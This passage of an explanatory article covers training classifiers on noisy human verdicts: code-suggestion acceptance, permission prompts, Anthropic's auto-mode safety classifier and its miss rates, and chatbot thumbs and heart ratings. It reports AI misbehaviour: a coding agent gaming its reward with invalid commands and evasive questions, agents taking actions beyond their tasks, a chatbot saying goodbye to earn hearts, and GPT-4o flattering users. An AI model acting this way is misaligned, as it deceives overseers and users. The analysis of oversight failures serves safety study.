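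The formula averages over the current model's own outputs, so verdicts on an older version's suggestions no longer apply once the weights change. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions to its users. Its model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting enough verdicts for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length, which could counteract the preference for fragments.

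The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. The last column of this table multiplies the two changes, assuming that both are relative and that the number of opportunities stayed the same:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Number of accepted suggestions |
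|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones. The 2022 filter would have done much worse, losing a fifth of acceptances. The newer models probably did better because they also improved the suggestions they showed.

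GitHub used verdicts differently from Cursor. It first trained its next edit model on pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. Pull requests contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone, and the model performed worse than one without the special training. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code. For reinforcement learning, it had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions against written criteria. It used users' verdicts at the end, to compare each promising version with the existing one on a small share of real requests. Training on the grader's scores makes it harder for the model to learn to exploit users' habits, but the model may learn the grader's mistakes instead, as the drawer-opening robot did.

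### Accepted code that programmers delete

Programmers sometimes press Tab before deciding whether they approve of the code. In *Reading Between the Lines*, some participants accepted a suggestion to see it with normal colouring or to find out what Copilot would add next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked first. The average checking time for suggestions accepted this way rises from 3.3 seconds to 15.2 when it includes checking done after acceptance. In the earlier example, 12 extra seconds of work after acceptance would raise the threshold for showing a suggestion from 15% to 3/(25 − 17), or 37.5%.

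The clearest figures on deletion come from Ansible Lightspeed, which writes code for automating computer systems. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) compared 40,938 accepted suggestions with the code later in users' files. Users had deleted 18% of the suggestions and heavily modified nearly 7%. The ordinary acceptance rate was 65.9%, but it fell to 49.1% when the researchers counted only suggestions kept at least half unchanged, with the critical parts intact. These rates are much higher than Copilot's, probably because Lightspeed users request each suggestion by describing a task.

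Logs can also miss acceptances. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) found 71 cases in which students started typing out a suggestion by hand. In 10 of them, the student pressed Tab before reaching the end, and in 53, the student changed the code immediately after completing it. A system that records only the Tab key would miss most of these cases.

It is less clear what happens over weeks or months. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites an analysis of 153 million changed lines of code, in which the share reverted or rewritten within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. That rise could have other causes, and the lines date from 2020 to 2023, before coding agents were common. *Will It Survive?* also notes that very little is known about how long agents' code lasts in a real project.

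Classifiers could be trained on whether suggestions survive in the code instead of whether programmers accept them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after a period such as ten minutes. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* matched about 2,000 survey responses from Copilot users in early 2022 with usage records. Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive people felt (0.24) than did any measure of whether the code survived for between 30 seconds and 10 minutes. However, acceptance rate explained only about 6% of the variation, and people can feel productive while accepting poor code. Survival is also an imperfect label, since programmers delete good code when their plans change.

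Cursor now uses whether edits stay in the code as part of the reward for Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks in the editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this training increased the share of edits that stayed by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies from users by 3.13%. The agent also learned two ways to avoid penalties. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent gave an invalid command, so the agent learned to give one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor then started counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward to stop the resulting decline in edits.

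## Permission prompts and mistaken approvals

Coding agents run commands as well as write code, and a bad command can delete files or leak private data. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission first. Each answer is an accept or reject verdict, so a company could collect millions of them and train a classifier to answer in the user's place, much as the Blocker replaced its overseer. How well this would work depends on how often people approve commands they should have rejected.

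Ordinary logs can't be used to measure mistaken approvals, because nobody has checked which of the approved commands were dangerous. The AI company Anthropic measured them for its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions now start in this mode on every plan.

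### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers rejected the command, so their miss rate was 86.4%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%:

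| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The company didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. That rate is needed to judge them fully, because a tester could catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything.

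In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although plans may also need changing more often. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

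The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than that from the planted commands, because users had chosen the mode themselves and a language model judged the harm.

Other researchers have found signs of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue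 or pressure to deliver, so they don't show that the user wants the same thing approved in future. Training a classifier on approvals treats them as evidence that the user does want this.

### Two error rates instead of one

The theory of learning from wrong labels began with a simpler case, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong, this chance is below one half, and the errors are independent. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage colleagues have searched. The searchers sometimes miss contraband or catch an innocent person. Given enough travellers, the officer can still find the correct rule by choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with about 10% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong about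 5% of travellers disagrees with about 14%.

People mistakenly approve dangerous commands much more often than they reject safe ones, so a single error rate doesn't suit permission prompts. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows a different error rate for each true class, which is known as class-conditional noise.

To see what this does to a classifier, take the testers' miss rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the share of all prompts that users reject in real use. Combining the two is only illustrative. One figure comes from paid testers and the other from everyday users, and some of the users' rejections were presumably correct. If η is the probability that a command is dangerous, the probability that a person rejects it is

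$$P(\text{rejected}) = 0.136\,\eta + 0.03\,(1-\eta) = 0.03 + 0.106\,\eta$$

People's rejection rate is 0.106 higher for dangerous commands than for safe ones. This gap equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as it is above zero, the verdicts contain some information about danger, even if people miss most dangerous commands.

A command that is certain to be dangerous has only a 13.6% chance of being rejected. A classifier trained on these verdicts would learn to predict 13.6% for it and, with a threshold of 0.5, would approve it and every other command. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not change the approvals. By Natarajan and colleagues' formula, the classifier would reject a command only if its probability of being dangerous exceeded (0.5 − 0.03)/0.106, or 443%, which is impossible.

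Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements fails too. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people judge a million of them:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |
| Total | 30,106 | 969,894 | 1,000,000 |

A rule that approves everything would match more of these verdicts than a perfect rule would. It differs from 30,106 of them, while the perfect rule differs from 864 + 29,970 = 30,834.

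The table also shows that a single rejection is weak evidence that a command is dangerous. Only 136 of the 30,106 rejected commands (0.45%) are dangerous. That is 4.5 times the rate among all commands, but labeling every rejected command as dangerous would mislabel about 220 safe commands for every dangerous one it labeled correctly.

### Moving the threshold or correcting the loss

If both error rates are known, there are two ways to learn from these verdicts. One is to move the threshold. A command with a 50% chance of being dangerous has a 0.03 + 0.106 × 0.5 = 8.3% chance of rejection, so the classifier should reject any command whose predicted chance of rejection is above 8.3%. Natarajan and colleagues give the general formula

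$$\text{threshold} = \frac{1 - \text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

and prove that the best classifier under this threshold makes the same decisions as the best one trained on true labels. The threshold can also go into the training itself, by giving each rejection 0.917/0.083, or about 11, times the weight of an approval. Saunders and colleagues gave blocked actions extra weight because they were rare. Here the reason is that most of the dangerous commands are among the approvals.

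If missing a dangerous command is 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the right cut-off is a 5% chance of danger instead of 50%. A command at that cut-off has a 3.53% chance of rejection, and the classifier would have to distinguish it from a certainly safe command, which has a 3% chance.

The other way is to correct the loss, as Agarwal and Manwani later did for right-or-wrong feedback. We replace the label in the log loss (1 for a dangerous command, 0 for a safe one) with a number a for each rejection and a number b for each approval, chosen so that the average is right for both kinds of command:

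$$0.136\,a + 0.864\,b = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.03\,a + 0.97\,b = 0$$

The first equation is for dangerous commands and the second for safe ones. The solution is a = 9.15 and b = −0.28. If ℓ_D is the loss when the true label is "dangerous" and ℓ_S the loss when it is "safe", the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell(\text{rejected}) = 9.15\,\ell_D - 8.15\,\ell_S \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell(\text{approved}) = 1.28\,\ell_S - 0.28\,\ell_D$$

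These average out to ℓ_D for a dangerous command and ℓ_S for a safe one, so minimising the corrected loss is, on average, the same as training on true labels. For logistic regression, the corrected loss is still convex, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. In a test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

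However, the correction makes the labels less stable. The corrected labels are 9.43 (1/0.106) apart instead of 1, so their variance is about 89 (1/0.106²) times that of the raw verdicts. The factor of 9.43 also appears in Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, where the error from limited data is multiplied by up to a constant times 1/gap. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a factor of 9.43 takes about 89 times as many examples.

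The number of verdicts needed to match one true label depends on how common dangerous commands are. If half of all commands of some kind are dangerous, estimating that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 true labels or about 2,700 verdicts, 27 times as many. The factor is less than 89 because verdicts that are nearly all approvals vary less than labels split evenly between two classes. For a kind of command that is dangerous once in 1,000 times, the factor is about 2,600.

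Both methods depend on the false-alarm rate, which is a guess here. If it were 1%, the threshold would be 7.3% and 1.3% of rejected commands would be dangerous. If it were 13.6%, people would reject safe and dangerous commands equally often, and no correction could recover anything. Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the correction whose classifier does best on held-out data. Planting commands with known answers, as Anthropic did, is more direct, but it requires harmless commands as well as dangerous ones.

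As in Pong, accuracy is a poor goal when danger is this rare. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, extends their methods to measures other than accuracy.

### When people tire

Class-conditional noise assumes that people's error rates are the same throughout, but the testers' miss rate rose from about 83% to 95% as a session went on. If the false-alarm rate stays at 3%, the gap nearly disappears:

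| Point in the session | Dangerous commands rejected | Gap | Variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.14 | 51 times |
| Whole study | 13.6% | 0.106 | 89 times |
| After 50 prompts | 5% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The larger problem is bias. Suppose commands for releasing a finished program come mostly at the end of a session, and one kind of release command is always dangerous. Users are tired by then and reject it only 5% of the time, which is below the 8.3% threshold, so the classifier always approves it. A correction based on the average rates would put its chance of being dangerous at (0.05 − 0.03)/0.106, or 19%. The same correction would give 132% for an equally dangerous command from the start of a session. More data would not reduce these errors, because both come from using average rates where they don't apply.

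If the logs record how many prompts the user has already answered, each stage of a session can have its own correction. This removes the bias, but the late verdicts would contribute almost nothing because their corrected labels vary so much. The false-alarm rate probably changes too, since a user who approves everything without reading also stops rejecting safe commands.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to prevent mistaken approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond its assigned tasks.

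| How the system asked for permission | Prompts per person | Approval of the excessive actions it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| For every action | 18 | 40% |
| Only when a model was unsure | 10 | 46% |
| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 67% |

People who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the excessive actions, although the difference between the first two groups is small. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to cause much fatigue. Some of the third group joined later without random assignment, and people in that group saw an excessive action only if their own rules said to ask. Having set the rules may have made them more trusting of the actions they were asked to approve. Most chose "ask" for nearly everything, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, when they were most likely to approve.

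People in the first group rejected about 6% of the required actions, so their gap was 0.54, five times the gap in the Claude Code illustration. They had a clear list of tasks to check against, and excessive actions were common. Even so, their approval rates ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Ratings of chatbot answers also have error rates that vary by item, which a two-class correction can't handle.

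### Asking several reviewers

A company could show each command to several people. If five reviewers make independent errors at the rates in the illustration, the chance that all five miss a dangerous command is 0.864⁵, or 48%. Here is how different ways of combining their verdicts would do:

| Reject the command if | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer rejects it | 13.6% | 3% |
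| Any of five rejects it | 52% | 14% |
| At least two of five reject it | 14% | 0.8% |
| A majority of five rejects it | 2% | 0.03% |

Majority voting misses more dangerous commands than a single reviewer does, because people who approve nearly everything will almost never form a majority against a command. Requiring two rejections catches about as many as a single reviewer, with about a quarter of the false alarms.

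These rules treat all reviewers as equally good. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had medical records in mind, and researchers still use the method there. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, for example, applies it to anaesthetists who rated the health of the same patients. For permission prompts, it would work like this:

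1. Give each command n a provisional probability of danger, qₙ, such as the share of reviewers who rejected it.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates, counting every command as partly dangerous and partly safe. If r is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval, reviewer m catches a share cₘ of dangerous commands and rejects a share fₘ of safe ones:

$$c_m = \frac{\sum_n q_n\, r_{nm}}{\sum_n q_n} \qquad\qquad f_m = \frac{\sum_n (1-q_n)\, r_{nm}}{\sum_n (1-q_n)}$$

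3. Use these rates to update each command's probability by Bayes' rule. Start from the odds of danger among all commands, d/(1 − d), where d is the average of the qₙ. Multiply by cₘ/fₘ for each reviewer who rejected the command and by (1 − cₘ)/(1 − fₘ) for each who approved it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers judge ten commands. A and B both reject the same two, C rejects two others, and nobody rejects the remaining six. One round gives:

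| Commands | Chance of danger at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| The two that A and B rejected | 67% | 93% |
| The two that C rejected | 33% | 6% |
| The six that nobody rejected | 0% | 3% |

In the first round, the method estimates that A and B each catch 67% of dangerous commands and that C catches 33%. In the second, the estimates are 87% for A and B and 6% for C. These estimates of reliability come only from who agrees with whom. Ten commands are far too few in practice, but the steps are the same for larger sets.

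*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that three reviewers are generally enough to determine each reviewer's error rates, provided they judge enough of the same items. The verdicts alone don't show which of the two classes of commands is dangerous, because swapping the class names fits the data equally well. The usual solution is to assume that every reviewer is right more often than wrong about each class. People who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands don't meet that condition, but with two classes it is enough to assume that they reject dangerous commands more often than safe ones.

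The method often improves on majority voting. On three sets of labels from paid online workers, it reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%. But it can settle on a poor solution if it starts from bad guesses.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, for any given true class, one reviewer's errors don't depend on another's. It treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which fails if reviewers agree for some other reason. In the example of ten commands, A and B might reject any command containing the word "delete", even one that only clears temporary files, while C reads every command and has found the only two that are dangerous. The verdicts would be the same as before, so the method would still rate C as the worst reviewer.

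The same problem arises if all the reviewers approve a familiar-looking command without reading it, because each approval increases the method's confidence that the command is safe. Tiredness also reduces the share of dangerous commands that the group catches. Five reviewers who have each answered more than 50 prompts would together catch 23% instead of 52%, even if their remaining errors were independent.

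Anthropic's figures show that people and classifiers can miss the same dangerous commands. The testers caught 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Having them check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

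Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial remedy that groups reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes, then combines the groups' verdicts. In a simulation with 80 reviewers in four groups, this gave more accurate labels than treating all 80 as independent. The method can't find a mistake that every group makes.

Usually only one person answers a permission prompt, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues faced this problem with office workers who correct a document classifier, in *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020). They gave each worker a trust score, the share of that person's labels that matched the classifier's, and ignored anyone whose score was too low. This improved the classifier in simulations where some workers answered at random. With permission prompts, a trust score could favour the wrong people. If one command in 1,000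 is dangerous, someone who approves everything agrees with a perfect classifier 99.9% of the time, while someone who catches every dangerous command but also rejects 3% of safe ones agrees only 97% of the time.

### Written criteria in place of training labels

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gave a general language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, written criteria for what auto mode should block, rather than training a classifier on users' verdicts. The instructions explain how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. They also list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending it outside the company or turning off security logs. Users can add their own rules.

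The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far in trying to help, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

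| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions the first has flagged, so it can only remove false alarms and add misses. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking a harmless action does little harm, because Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user. With these numbers, about 17% of the final blocks would be of dangerous actions, compared with 0.45% of the human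 rejections in the earlier illustration.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company says a miss rate of 17% may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. A later test with planted commands suggests that few people read prompts that carefully.

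Anthropic did use human verdicts for testing. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Rejections are poor training labels because most are false alarms, but they can help reviewers find dangerous commands. At the rates in the illustration, a reviewer would find dangerous commands 4.5 times as often among rejected commands as among commands chosen at random, and could throw out the false alarms.

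However, a test set of 52 is so small that nine misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any danger that nobody noticed, which makes a classifier look better if it misses the same things as people. In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 of all 1,053 dangerous commands (11%), but only six of the 143 that the testers had rejected (4.2%). A test built only from those rejections would have understated its miss rate by more than half. Adding actions that someone flagged later reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

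Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A request might not say, for example, that the agent should delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the tasks allowed and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed. The gap between its block rates for the two groups was therefore only 0.09, slightly smaller than in the illustration with human verdicts. The classifiers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of the actions that went beyond what the tasks allowed.

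Most of these misses were not failures to recognise danger. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered, so the classifiers had no way to know it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%, which raised its gap to 0.90. (The 67% differs from the earlier 13 in 24 because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. In three runs on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.)

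The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the classifiers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with it, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. But the sentences contained the same rules the researchers used to decide which actions were excessive, so the improvement should be smaller for users who describe their limits less completely.

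## Thumbs up and thumbs down on chatbot answers

A chatbot continues whether or not users rate its answers, and very few do, whereas a coding agent stops until its user answers the permission prompt. Because chatbot ratings come only from people who chose to give them, training a classifier on them must account for missing ratings as well as mistaken ones.

Companies use these ratings to train reward models, which score answers by how well people would judge them. If each rating concerns a single answer, the reward model is a two-class classifier like the spam filter. The training algorithm then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers and less likely to give low-scoring ones.

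### A classifier for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier on user feedback to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. To choose which kind of feedback to use, they compared new users' first-day ratings with whether those users were still using the chatbot in the second week. When the share of answers given a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up and thumbs down was associated with 5% higher and 7% lower odds, respectively. The researchers chose hearts. These are only correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both send more hearts and come back more often.

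Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example had up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They replaced the output layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model with one that gives a single score, and trained the model with the log loss.

The extra hearts leave the scores uncalibrated, as reweighting did for the Blocker. At these proportions, an answer scored at 50% has about a 0.9% chance of getting a heart. The scores are still usable for ranking answers. In 85% of random pairs of one answer with a heart and one without, the classifier ranked the answer with the heart higher. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score correlated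 at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so this doesn't show how far the scores can be trusted once a chatbot is trained on them.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

To train on the scores, the researchers had a larger model write four answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest score, and trained the model to make that answer more likely. A penalty kept the model from changing too much from its original behaviour. Even choosing the best of four answers can spread a habit quickly. If one answer in 100 contains a phrase and the classifier always scores those answers highest, the phrase will appear in 3.9% of the selected answers, because 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039.

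Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts, and gave each to a random group of users:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
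| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

On a million prompts, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the other two about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain, about 9.7%, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

Both retrained chatbots were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages made no sense. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often send one as they leave. The classifier correctly associated goodbyes with hearts, but those users were presumably pleased with the conversation they had just had, which a chatbot doesn't provide by saying goodbye early.

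Users also gave hearts mostly in certain uses, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues consider it useful mainly for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the safety model to counteract these low scores. For the goodbyes, they suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high.

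### Rating one answer or choosing between two

The helpfulness model learned from a different kind of verdict. Experts saw two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. Reward models usually learn from such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the loss for one comparison as

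$$-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. If people are in a better mood when they write poems than when they fill in tax forms, that doesn't affect a comparison between two poems.

Single ratings do not control for differences between tasks. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are role-play and half are pictures, and 3% of the role-play and 1% of the pictures get a thumbs up. A classifier that recognised only the task would rank a random liked answer above a random unliked one 63% of the time, counting ties as half, but it could not help choose between two role-play answers. Differences like this may account for part of the heart classifier's 85%, but they do not affect the comparison of ten chatbots, which used the same prompts for each.

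Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public collection of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. The resulting classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but the test removed the main difficulty of real ratings, where a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising the task. In the test, every prompt was equally likely to have a 1 or a 0, so recognising the task didn't help.

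Comparisons also have weaknesses. They show which answer is better but not whether either is good, and their scores are hard to compare across prompts. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. When they used low scores to find difficult prompts, role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented by a factor of four. Annotators also disagree, which can hide the effect of training. When the researchers tested a reward model against one random annotator's choices, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training, but on pairs where three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Users normally see only one answer, so collecting comparisons usually requires paying annotators or interrupting users to ask them to choose.

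### Training the chatbot directly

It is also possible to train a chatbot on single good and bad answers without a separate reward model. The idea comes from the formula for the drawer-opening robot, in which training multiplies an outcome's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Turned around, the formula gives a reward from the change in probability:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

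Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π₀ and π_θ are the probabilities that the original and current chatbots give that answer. With β = 0.5, an answer that has become ten times as likely has a reward of 1.15. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO, which Jung, Han and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats this reward as the total in a logistic regression and trains with the ordinary log loss:

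$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\log \sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\right]$$

The threshold δ is halfway between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. Lowering the BCO loss makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, the BCO loss is always higher than the pairwise loss, so lowering it also limits the pairwise loss. This is because σ(a)σ(b) is less than σ(a + b) for any two numbers a and b. Here a is the good answer's reward minus δ, and b is δ minus the bad answer's reward, so their sum is the difference between the two rewards.

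Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a different loss:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[\lambda_g\left(1-\sigma(r_\theta - z)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\lambda_b\left(1-\sigma(z - r_\theta)\right)\right]$$

The weights λ can make up for having many more answers of one kind than the other. The reference point z estimates the average reward of the current chatbot's answers, so it measures how far training has moved the chatbot. The name comes from Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel each further gain or loss less strongly.

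The two losses treat surprising ratings differently. Suppose an answer got a thumbs up but its reward is 4 below the threshold or reference point. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the reward has magnitude 1 − σ(−4), or 0.98. For KTO with λ = 1, the magnitude is σ(−4)(1 − σ(−4)), or 0.018. KTO therefore almost ignores ratings that conflict strongly with the chatbot's current rewards. This limits the harm from mistaken ratings, but it also means the chatbot learns little from correct ratings of its worst errors.

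BCO assumes that good and bad answers come from similar prompts. If the prompts differ, it partly learns to tell them apart. Its designers suggest weighting the bad answers so that their prompts resemble those of the good ones. KTO assumes that one S-shaped curve describes how much people value an answer. Both methods need bad answers, so neither can learn from hearts alone.

Jung and colleagues found that BCO did about as well as a standard pairwise method when trained on paired data. KTO has done less well on feedback from real conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used KTO to train two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, using two collections of conversations. Vicuna's score stayed at about 6.1 on a set of short questions but fell on a harder set from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection. Mistral's score rose from 3.1 to 3.9 or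 5.1 on the short questions, and from −19.0 to −18.8 or 11.7 on the harder set. Instead of thumbs ratings, the study used a language model to infer from each user's next message whether they were satisfied. In a check on full conversations, the model sorted only 55% of messages correctly into positive, negative and no feedback.

### Flattery in GPT-4o and in Meta's characters

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it within days. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It still considered this signal useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also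 believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If people tend to like flattery, the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

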